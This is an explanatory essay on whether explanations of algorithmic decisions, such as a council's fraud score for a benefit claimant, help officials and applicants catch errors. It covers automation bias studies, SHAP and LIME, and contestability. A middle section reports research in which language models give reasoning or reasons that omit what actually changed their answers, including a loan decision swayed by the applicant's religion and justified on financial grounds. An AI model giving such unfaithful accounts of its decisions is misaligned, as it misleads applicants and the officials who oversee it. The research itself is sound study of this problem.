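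Some of the best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which studied the hotline staff who use Allegheny County's child-welfare score. A technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases than when the score was correct, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller had told them and with the family's records. The study shows that trained staff can notice bad scores in their ordinary work, but it did not test explanations.

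### Do results from crowd workers apply to caseworkers?

Most of the laboratory evidence comes from people who have never decided a benefit claim. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and seven experiments used a simulated AI system. About half of the papers mention the problem of recruiting lay people for tasks outside their expertise.

Officials have advantages over these participants because they know the rules, can open the rest of the file, and may have to answer for a bad decision. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which accountability to other people reduced automation bias, but also research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased overreliance. Both are common in benefit offices. The crowd workers in the used-car experiment had to spend at least 20 seconds on a listing and could reject the advice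 with one click, whereas a caseworker may have a queue of files and a form to fill in each time she overrules the score.

The tutoring experiment is one of the few that gave trained people and crowd workers the same task. The tutors followed wrong advice less often than the crowd workers, but they also rejected more correct advice, so their overall accuracy was lower, at 71 per cent against 75. Written reasons increased the rate at which tutors followed wrong advice by nine points and the rate for crowd workers by four, and with reasons alone the two groups no longer differed significantly. This is weak support for the idea that training protects people from persuasive explanations. However, the tutors' average age was 22, so the result may not apply to someone with twenty years' experience in a benefit office.

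People tend to agree with a system more often after seeing an explanation. This has been found with car prices, loans and tutoring, and among both trained and untrained people, so caseworkers probably do it too. The size of the effect is much harder to predict. Laboratory participants are usually given much the same facts as the model, so an explanation can only reorganize information they already have. Officials may have other sources: the hotline staff had a caller's account, and Petrie's caseworker can telephone to find out more. Whether an explanation helps her probably depends on whether it prompts her to call, and research on the conditions that reduce overreliance is relevant to that question.

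A council could test its own staff without relying on these experiments. It could add files that the system is known to have scored wrongly to the caseworkers' queue, show an explanation with the score for some of them and only the score for the others, and count how many errors caseworkers caught with and without explanations. It would also need to include files where the score was right, since a caseworker who rejects every score would catch every error.

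## When do explanations reduce overreliance?

The caseworker could telephone Petrie about her deposits, but the call takes time and the score is usually right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people, often without noticing, weigh the effort of checking advice against what they gain by being right. If checking takes as much work as doing the task alone, many people will accept the answer without checking.

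On this account, explanations did little to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because they saved people little effort. For example, estimating the calories in a photographed meal takes about as much work as checking an AI system's estimate for each ingredient. An explanation should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation makes the AI's answer easy to check.

### Five experiments with mazes

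Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with 731 online participants, who had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system recommended an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Its explanation was a line drawn through the maze to the recommended exit. When the recommendation was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

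In the first experiment, the line showing the route to the recommended exit made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the line accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the recommended exit, and they chose the right exit more often overall. In the second experiment, some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead. They accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw the line, and about as often as people who got no explanation, presumably because matching the words to the maze was tedious.

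A third, exploratory experiment made the mistakes obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth experiment, people overrelied less when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent. The fifth measured how much pay people would give up to have the explanation. They gave up more for harder mazes, and more for a drawn line than for written directions.

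These results are the best evidence that explanations can do more than persuade, but they depended on favourable conditions. Every wrong recommendation came with a visible flaw, and participants had practised with feedback on their answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that methods such as SHAP give people only a rough idea of a system's reasoning and may not show whether its answer is right.

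### Explanations that work like proofs

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the system's answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from published studies by whether the explanation let people verify the system's recommendation, and by whether the person and the system together did better than either did alone. The pair did better in all five tests with verifiable explanations, which included mazes and trivia questions. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better when people saw only the system's recommendation and its confidence. Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were published, so the clean split is weaker evidence than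 a successful prediction would have been.

Two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* also fit the theory. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Showing part of the explanation reduced overreliance compared with showing none, and showing all of it reduced it further. In tasks like these, people can check much of a full explanation at a glance.

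A verifiable explanation can make even a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a system that sorts images into 1,000 categories with 10 per cent accuracy, helping a person who is 80 per cent accurate alone. If its explanations let her recognise every correct answer, she accepts those and solves the rest herself, so her accuracy rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent. Her trust in each accepted answer is warranted, even though the system is usually wrong.

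Explanations that don't let people check the answer can mislead them in two ways. A system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, as when it classes a hostile film review as favourable because of the praise in its opening lines. It can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead the person to reject the answer. Fok and Weld add that, for a single decision, an explanation need not describe how the system reached its answer. A reason that software found afterwards is enough if the official can confirm that it settles the case.

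### The payslip and the risk score

Suppose Petrie's refusal had read, "Your recorded income is 2,400 euros a month, and the limit is 2,100." The caseworker could check the recorded income against the payslip in about a minute. If the payslip showed 1,400, she would have found an error. If the refusal had said only "Your risk score is high," she would have had no figure to check.

The attribution letter is riskier than either because it looks checkable. The caseworker can confirm from the bank statements that there were five irregular cash deposits, but this confirms only what went into the score, not where the money came from. After checking each item, she may feel that she has verified the conclusion.

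People can become worse at checking facts against a document when software explains the document to them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30 per cent of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as people with the full article, and faster. People with the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more of the details and caught fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, so a model with more neutral instructions might do less harm.

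In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) also found that people used the underlying evidence less when they had a written explanation. Their 208 participants decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, and could open the evidence with a click. They used it less when given an explanation even though they rated it the most useful thing on the screen. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) discusses a fact-checking experiment in which people followed wrong advice no more often with explanations that quoted the evidence than with no explanation.

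A council could apply these findings by putting the payslip beside the income figure and leaving out the paragraph about why the figure is right.

### Which public decisions can officials check?

The ground for a decision matters more here than the agency or the software.

| Ground for the decision | What an official can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Income is 300 euros over the limit | The payslip and the subtraction | Little, if the payslip is genuine and covers the right month |
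| The applicant has lived in the city for 14 months and the rule requires 24 | The population register and the tenancy agreement | Whether the register is up to date |
| A high score for misreported circumstances | Whether the inputs to the score are accurate | Whether the applicant misreported anything |
| A high risk that a visitor will overstay a visa | The applicant's travel history | What the applicant will do |

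Even in the easy cases, checking an explanation can mainly confirm a decision, not refute it. Fok and Weld note that an illegal path through a maze does not prove that there is no legal one. Likewise, a wrong income figure shows that the council's stated reason is wrong, but Petrie could still have too much in savings.

Fok and Weld count both fraud detection and predictions of reoffending among the tasks where explanations have not allowed verification. But an official can check a suspicion of fraud in a way that they cannot check a prediction of reoffending, for example by asking Petrie, her sister or an employer whether she had a third job.

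No one can check in advance whether a prisoner will reoffend. Two people with identical files may behave differently, and when a visa is refused, no one learns whether the applicant would have overstayed. Fok and Weld suggest that in such cases it is appropriate for a person to follow a system when she should expect it to do better than she would. To judge that, an official needs to compare the system's track record on similar cases with her own, and a list of the factors behind one prediction is a poor substitute for that comparison.

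### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to change how people use explanations through cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove in 75 per cent of the meals.

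Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others, in the forcing designs, had to click a button to see them, commit to an answer first, or wait 30 seconds. The table gives the results for the first step, choosing which ingredient to remove, on the meals where the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate explanation | 64% | 8% |
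| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost because of bad advice. Across all the meals it made almost no difference, with people getting 57 per cent of ingredients right with forcing and 56 per cent with immediate explanations. These averages imply that people followed correct advice roughly 67 per cent of the time with forcing and 72 per cent with immediate explanations. Forcing did make people better at telling good advice from bad, as the gap between how often they followed each was about 19 points instead of 8. But most of the advice was right, so following good advice slightly less often nearly cancelled the gains from following bad advice less.

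This may be why reviewers disagree about forcing. Raees and Papangelis list it among the methods that improve appropriate reliance, whereas *Justified or Just Convincing* (2026) reports that it reduces overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. A fall in overreliance is not enough to show better judgement. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how much people rely on advice from how well they choose which advice to follow. If a system is right in seven cases out of ten and an official follows it in seven, she could be right in as few as four cases or as many as ten, depending on which seven she follows.

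Participants found the forcing designs more complex than immediate explanations. Across designs, people who reported trusting the AI or liking the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A council that let caseworkers pick the screen they liked best might therefore choose the one with which they miss the most errors.

Forcing also helped people more if they were high in "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2 to 11 per cent among people high in this trait. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved at the easier step of spotting the right ingredient.

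*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of a task closer to public administration, in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. On the verification account, a possible reason is that people who pause over a forecast of violence may have nothing more to notice, whereas pausing over a photograph of a meal may let them notice the potatoes that the AI missed.

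### Showing doubt and disagreement

Other designs try to expose a system's weak points. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contained an inconsistency. But a model will not always contradict itself when it is wrong, and people may not check its sources. Warren and colleagues note that in one question-answering study, people clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time.

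Displays of uncertainty have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that compared a standing disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but generally did not help people rely on the right answers. Some participants became more confident after relying on the system badly. A plain warning may help in a narrower way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which telling people that the AI could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias in a simple image-classification task.

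A more ambitious proposal, evaluative AI, drops the recommendation and presents evidence for and against each option. Petrie's caseworker would see the deposits and changes of address on one side and the regular rent payments on the other, but not the 74. Fok and Weld think this may stop people from settling on one answer too early, though it takes them more time. The caseworker would also still lack the same fact about the sister.

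### Stakes, caseloads and time

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that higher stakes increased overreliance, whereas the maze bonus suggests that people check more carefully when more depends on the answer. Fifty-two people diagnosed an invented bone disease from pictures of creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with AI recommendations that were wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group read that the disease was life-threatening and could earn a £4.50 bonus, while the other read that it was mild and could earn £1.50. The high-stakes group took longer over its decisions with AI support but accepted more wrong recommendations.

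The sample was small, but the contrast with the mazes makes sense. Anyone who works at a maze long enough will find the exit, while studying an ambiguous picture for longer may only make people less sure. Johnson suggests that under pressure they may then defer to the AI. Higher stakes would therefore help most where the official has some way to work out the right answer.

In a benefit office, the high stakes also fall mostly on the claimant. Petrie could lose her home because of a wrong refusal, but the caseworker may face no consequences if Petrie does not ask for a review. On the cost-benefit account, the caseworker's own incentives determine how much she checks.

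*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people under time pressure overrelied more when they saw the AI's advice before deciding than under other arrangements. This difference did not appear without time pressure. Making caseworkers record their own view first might help, but it adds a step to every file, and too many such steps can defeat their purpose. *Who Does What* cites research in which forcing measures made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors.

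A caseworker has time for only some checks. With 30 files and a seven-hour day, she has about 14 minutes for each. Comparing an income figure with a payslip on every file would take her about half an hour in total. A 20-minute telephone call on every file would take ten hours. Calling only the five applicants she was about to refuse because of their scores would take an hour and 40 minutes, but the council would still have to give her fewer files to make room for the calls.

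## Do explanations describe how the decision was really made?

A caseworker with 14 minutes for a file will look first at whatever the explanation lists first. If Petrie's screen lists irregular cash deposits first, the caseworker will phone about them. The call is worth making only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that the deposits did most to raise the score to 74. The methods that produce such lists run the model again on altered inputs and summarise the results, rather than extracting reasons from the model itself.

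### Where the 19 points come from

According to Petrie's attribution letter, cash deposits added 19 points. SHAP calculates such figures using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the score as the winnings.

Suppose that Petrie's second employer adds 8 points and her rent payments take off 5, whatever else is in her file. The average applicant scores 41. An applicant with Petrie's deposits and otherwise average details scores 55. With only her changes of address the score is 47, and with both it is 71. The number of points that the deposits and the changes of address each add depends on which one the method counts first.

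| Order of counting | Deposits add | Changes of address add |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits first | 14 | 16 |
| Changes of address first | 24 | 6 |
| Average | 19 | 11 |

SHAP reports the averages, or estimates of them when there are too many combinations of inputs to score. Four inputs have only 16 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion.

Ten of the 30 points in this example arise only when the deposits and the moves occur together, and the method splits them evenly between the two. If Petrie's deposits had been average, her score would have fallen by 24 points, to 50, rather than by 19, but she can't learn this from the letter.

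The method also needs a rule for leaving an input out, because the model cannot score a blank. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley methods. Some versions replace the missing input with values from applicants in general, which can create impossible applicants, such as someone with two employers' earnings reports and no job. Others use values from applicants who resemble Petrie on the inputs already counted, which can give credit to an input the model ignores. If people with two employers tend to have irregular deposits, then learning that someone has two employers raises the expected score, even if the formula never uses the number of employers. The two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent, but jobs, income and housing are related.

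LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), works from altered copies of Petrie's file, such as one with three deposits or one with a single change of address. It fits a weighted sum of a few inputs to the copies' scores, counting the copies most like the real file most heavily. Because the software draws the copies at random, a second run can give the inputs different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this uncertainty. Somebody also has to decide how similar a copy must be to count. If the score climbs steeply with each of the first few deposits and then levels off, a narrow comparison and a wide one would give the deposits different weights.

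If a list of hand-written rules and a neural network gave every possible applicant the same score, SHAP would produce the same figures for both, given the same comparison group. This is reasonable for a method that measures how a model behaves, but it means the figures cannot be a record of the steps either program took to reach an applicant's score.

### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods across four real datasets and eight models, and found that they often explained the same prediction differently. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84 per cent had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them. Sarpong and Commey put the median rank correlation between methods in that research below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the inputs and 0 means unrelated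 rankings.

Suppose one method ranks Petrie's inputs as deposits, changes of address, second employer and rent, and another puts deposits third but keeps the rest in the same order. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.4. A caseworker with time for one question would ask about the deposits after reading the first list and about the changes of address after reading the second.

Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which method is correct, since each defines importance differently. They cite a mathematical result that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. This is a fair defence of the methods, but Petrie gets only one list and isn't told how importance was defined.

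Explanations can also change when the decision does not. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, cites research in which nearly identical inputs with the same prediction received very different explanations, and argues that an explanation this unstable is worse than none. That seems too strong. If several methods and repeated runs all rank deposits as the top factor, the council has decent evidence that deposits mattered, and it could print only the reasons that pass this check. But this depends on the council's willingness, because an institution can make an explanation look fairer than the system it describes.

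### Reasons from a language model

A council may also have a language model turn its figures into prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a prompt for this, which gives the model the three largest SHAP values along with the person's details, the prediction and the cut-off. For Petrie, those values would be for the deposits, the moves and the second employer. Her regular rent payments, the only input in her favour, would not be among the three.

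In Nevada, a language model is used closer to the decision. The state's employment agency has bought a Google-run tool for unemployment-benefit appeals. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, says the tool reviews hearing transcripts, applies state law and drafts the rulings. *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, from the same outlet, reports that officials say a person must verify the output. Accuracy problems had delayed the rollout.

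A tool like this can produce reasons as easily as rulings. A standard way to test whether such reasons are faithful is to add something to a question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasons mention it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by arranging multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this test GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, which cut accuracy by as much as 36 per cent. The models' step-by-step explanations defended the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

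Newer models generate a long reasoning trace before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints, such as a suggested answer, and counted how often the trace acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The traces acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of 10,276 changed answers, with rates ranging from 40 to 90 per cent by model. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 75 per cent, which Young attributes partly to blunter hints and a looser standard for what counted as acknowledgement. The rates therefore depend on the test as well as the model.

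Petrie would see only the final text, where models mention the hint much less often than in their reasoning traces. A keyword search by Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the trace mentioned the hint and the answer left it out in 55 per cent of 10,506 cases. An agency that sends the letter and deletes the trace therefore loses the better record of what influenced the decision.

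Instructing a model to disclose its influences can increase disclosure, but it can also produce false reports. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 leading models, whose responses mentioned a planted hint in 21 per cent of trials. That figure includes trials in which the hint changed nothing, so it is not comparable with Young's. When explicitly instructed to report hints, the models mentioned them in 100 per cent of trials. But they also reported hints in 68 per cent of questions that contained none, and their accuracy fell by 16 points.

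Explanations of benefit decisions may be especially likely to leave out what influenced them, because most of what an agency knows about an applicant is in documents. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models evidence of a user's preferences and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to follow them. Every model's reasoning did so less often when the evidence came from a retrieved document than when it was in the request, and less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes.

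The loan test in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to Petrie's situation. The study had seven models act as loan, hiring and admissions officers, and varied single details of the applications. In one pair of loan applications with identical finances, a sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model cited religion in neither explanation. In one it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying, and in the other it treated the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. The average effect is small, but an applicant whose loan did depend on that sentence would have read a financial reason that had not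 made the difference.

Some stated reasons are false. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among candidates and name what a rejected one's profile lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile did contain the fact the model said was missing. Larger models probably make this mistake less often, but false details do reach applicants, as in the letter that accused Kémy Adé of claiming to build robot panels.

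### Is leaving something out unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one, since any short account of a vast calculation leaves things out. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis, and if the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed something. In some models more than half of the "unfaithful" reasoning passed one of these tests. Sampling more explanations also sometimes made a mention of the hint more likely. One small model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning a professor's suggestion at least once in 16 attempts, but extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the formatting or hidden data.

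Unfaithful reasoning can also be rare when nobody plants a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 leading models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. GPT-4o-mini systematically gave contradictory answers, each with plausible reasoning, to 13 per cent of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when given time to reason, did so for 0.04 per cent.

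So not everything a model writes about its answers is invention. The objection is less help to an institution that has to give reasons, because Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors, and a refused applicant needs the same. If religion tipped the decision, it hardly helps the applicant that the paragraph about debt also influenced it.

There is even less reason to trust a letter when the model writes it after somebody else has decided. Suppose the council gives a model Petrie's file, tells it that the claim failed and asks for reasons. The model will write about cash deposits and frequent moves. If the council had said that the claim succeeded, the model would have used the same file to write about two steady jobs and regular rent payments. Both letters would read well. The letter is still some evidence, because a file with nothing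 against the applicant might produce a strained one, but an acceptable letter is almost as likely after a wrong refusal as after a right one.

Records from the time of the decision are better evidence of how it was made. Canada's immigration department now sends the officer's decision notes with its refusal letters, according to its page *Explaining application refusals* (2025). People's accounts of their own reasons can be unreliable too, and an officer can fill the notes with stock grounds, but the notes at least come from the person who decided.

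When software made a decision, an agency can test the stated reason by changing the input and running the system again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this approach. In one case, a language model had misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because the code used the names "max" and "min" misleadingly. When the researchers changed the names, the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. A complete investigation cost a dollar or two. The researchers also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI system predict what such edits would do. For now, rerunning the case is the more dependable check, but it can't test a letter explaining an official's decision, because there is no program to rerun.

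### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that institutions should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand directly. As Leonelli summarises the case, explanations added afterwards are unstable, are often unfaithful to the model and do not guarantee accountability.

Petrie's council could replace its model with a scorecard. Everyone starts at 35. Each irregular deposit adds 5 points, each change of address adds 4, a second employer adds 6, and regular rent payments subtract 4. Petrie has five irregular deposits, three changes of address, a second employer and regular rent payments, which gives a score of 35 + 25 + 12 + 6 − 4 = 74. The letter can print this sum, which is the whole calculation, so the explanation requires no approximation and two departments cannot give different accounts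 of it.

For a score built from a few dozen numbers, this is a strong argument, and the council should have to show that a black box is accurate enough to justify the loss. Leonelli points out that the choice is not always available, because a decision tree cannot read a hearing transcript. He proposes, but has not yet tested, having a language model extract the facts and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked facts and probabilities that experts draw up in advance, so that people could inspect the reasoning. He concedes that turning text into the network's categories is an unsolved problem. If the language model recorded the sister's repayments as wages, the network would calculate correctly from a false fact.

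A readable model can still be wrong. The scorecard refuses Petrie just as the black box did, and nothing in it justifies 5 points per deposit. Readers may not notice such errors. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see inside a model that predicted the prices of flats were worse at spotting its large mistakes than people who could not.

If the money came from Petrie's sister, the scorecard letter faithfully explains a bad decision. An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a correct result. Barez and colleagues describe research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a memorised table of approximate sums with a separate calculation, but when the researchers asked for its method, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Petrie's refusal could likewise be correct if she had an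 undeclared job, even if the letter cited the wrong entries in her file. The council can test whether the letter is faithful by changing those entries and running the score again, but to test whether the refusal was right, someone has to find out where the money came from.

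## Can people tell from an explanation that a decision about them was wrong?

Petrie knows where the money came from, so she can tell without an explanation that the council misjudged her. She needs something that will make the council change its mind. Other people have less evidence. Someone refused a bank loan, for example, may believe that she would have repaid it, but nobody can check, and she may have only the bank's explanation to work with.

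Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that standard explanations can show someone that a model makes mistakes about people like her, but not that it made one in her case.

### Three decisions about one person

The argument depends on distinguishing the actual decision from two others the institution could have reached. All three concern a fact, y, that the institution cannot observe directly. For Petrie's council, y is 1 if an applicant misreported her circumstances and 0 if she did not.

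| Decision | Rule | In Petrie's case |
|---|---|---|
| The one that fits the true facts, d* | Refuse if y = 1 | Approve, if the money came from her sister |
| The one her features warrant, d(x) | Refuse if p(x) > τ | Refuse, if more than 70% of people with her features misreported |
| The actual one, d̂(x̃) | Refuse if p̂(x̃) > τ | Refuse, because the model's estimate is 74% |

Here x stands for her features, such as her deposits and changes of address, and p(x) is the true probability that someone with those features misreported. The threshold τ is 0.7. The council knows neither x nor p(x) for certain, so it uses the features in its records, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂. (Petrie's council also refuses at exactly 70, which makes no difference to the argument.)

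Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively contestable if it differs from d* and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). "Normative" refers only to the institution's own aims. They leave aside whether 70 is a fair cut-off because most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and a council that wants to refuse only people who misreported has its own reason to reverse a mistaken refusal.

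A refusal can be wrong even if nothing malfunctioned. If the scores are accurate, 26 of every 100 applicants who score 74 reported honestly, but the council refuses all 100. It accepted some mistaken refusals when it chose a cut-off. If Petrie is one of the 26, no explanation of the model will show her an error, because the data and the model are both sound.

### Explanations and common sense

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, describe and criticise the reasoning behind the hope that explanations expose errors. The reasoning is that an explanation describes what a model does, and people judge whether that makes sense by comparing it with what they already know. In their best example, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data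 was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster treatment. But anyone who knew a little medicine could see that it would be dangerous to treat them as low-risk.

Common sense helps less when a pattern is merely strange. If the model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, even a doctor might not know whether it had found something real. People are also easily satisfied by a good story. Selbst and Barocas discuss an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing their paper, they disagreed about which animal appeared in the snow, and they suspect the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped.

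Freiesleben and colleagues test the idea in its most favourable form, by assuming that the person's intuition is correct. They pair three common intuitions with the explanation most likely to conflict with each:

- Similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation may reveal a near-identical applicant who would have got a different one.
- More of a good thing should not hurt. LIME may reveal that a higher income lowered the score.
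- Some facts should settle the matter. An "anchor", a short rule that almost guarantees the model's result for similar people, may reveal that the model treats those facts as grounds for the opposite decision.

Under certain conditions, each conflict provably means the model is wrong somewhere near the person. But in some constructed cases, the conflict is real and the person's own decision is correct.

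In their example, each loan applicant has a single feature, a value between 0 and 1 that equals the applicant's true chance of repaying. The lender should accept anyone whose chance is above 0.5. The model has instead learned to estimate this chance as twice the value for applicants below 0.5, and as 2 minus twice the value for the rest.

| Applicant's value | True chance | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Warranted decision |
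|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Accept | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Accept | Accept |

The applicant at 0.20 learns from a counterfactual explanation that the model would have accepted her at about 0.25. (Freiesleben and colleagues use exactly 0.25, where the estimate only equals the threshold, so the table uses 0.26.) She objects that like cases should be treated alike. She is right, and since neither she nor the applicant at 0.26 is likely to repay, one of the two decisions must be wrong. The error was accepting the other applicant, so the lender would still refuse her after fully correcting the model.

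The applicant at 0.60 illustrates the conflict with LIME. The lender was right to accept her, even though the model's estimate of 0.80 is too high and its estimate falls as the value rises near 0.60, which is absurd.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar case in real data. They trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records, and it rejected an applicant who had asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382.

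These proofs rule out certainty, but a person may need less than that. If two applicants really are alike and exactly one of the decisions about them is wrong, then with no other information each has about an even chance of having received the wrong one. That is far above the 10 per cent error rate assumed earlier for the council's refusals, and it would justify a second look. But any cut-off separates people who are nearly identical, and an algorithm that generates counterfactuals searches for just such a pair. An applicant who scores 70 can always point to one who scores 69, which is no evidence that the model misjudged either of them.

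The loan for 38 more is better evidence because no sensible cut-off would favour the larger request. But it is mainly evidence about the tree as a whole, which was right about only 68 per cent of the applicants in the test, while approving everybody would have been right about 70 per cent. The rejected applicant therefore has good reason to distrust all of the tree's decisions, including its approvals of other people.

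### Mistakes that counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, asking only for enough evidence to start a review. Whether a counterfactual explanation provides that evidence depends on what went wrong.

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination, because the complaint is about the ground for the decision, not its accuracy. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself to show discrimination, but the rejected person has to be told this. A model might accept a white man but reject a Black woman with the same record, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed. To rule this out for five yes-or-no characteristics, an employer would have to test 31 combinations of changes. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can also pick a harmless one, such as an extra year of experience.

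A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about someone unusual. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated his risk as low if he ate meat. That makes sense for most vegans, who may lack iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation helps him spot the error only if he knows about vegan diets, anaemia and his own illness, and connects them.

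Counterfactuals are least useful for finding errors in the data. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has recorded her debts incorrectly, she can spot the mistake if the explanation happens to mention her ratio of debt to income, which she can calculate herself, but not if it mentions only the size of her deposit. Huang and Grote think the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is right. Selbst and Barocas pointed out that Sandra Wachter and colleagues, the legal scholars who popularised counterfactual explanations, gave only one example of using a counterfactual to contest a decision. That example involved inaccurate or missing data, and Wachter and colleagues conceded that contesting a decision would probably require some understanding of the model's logic.

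### When equally good models disagree

Freiesleben and colleagues therefore look beyond explanations for evidence that would justify reversing a decision, such as disagreement among equally well-supported models.

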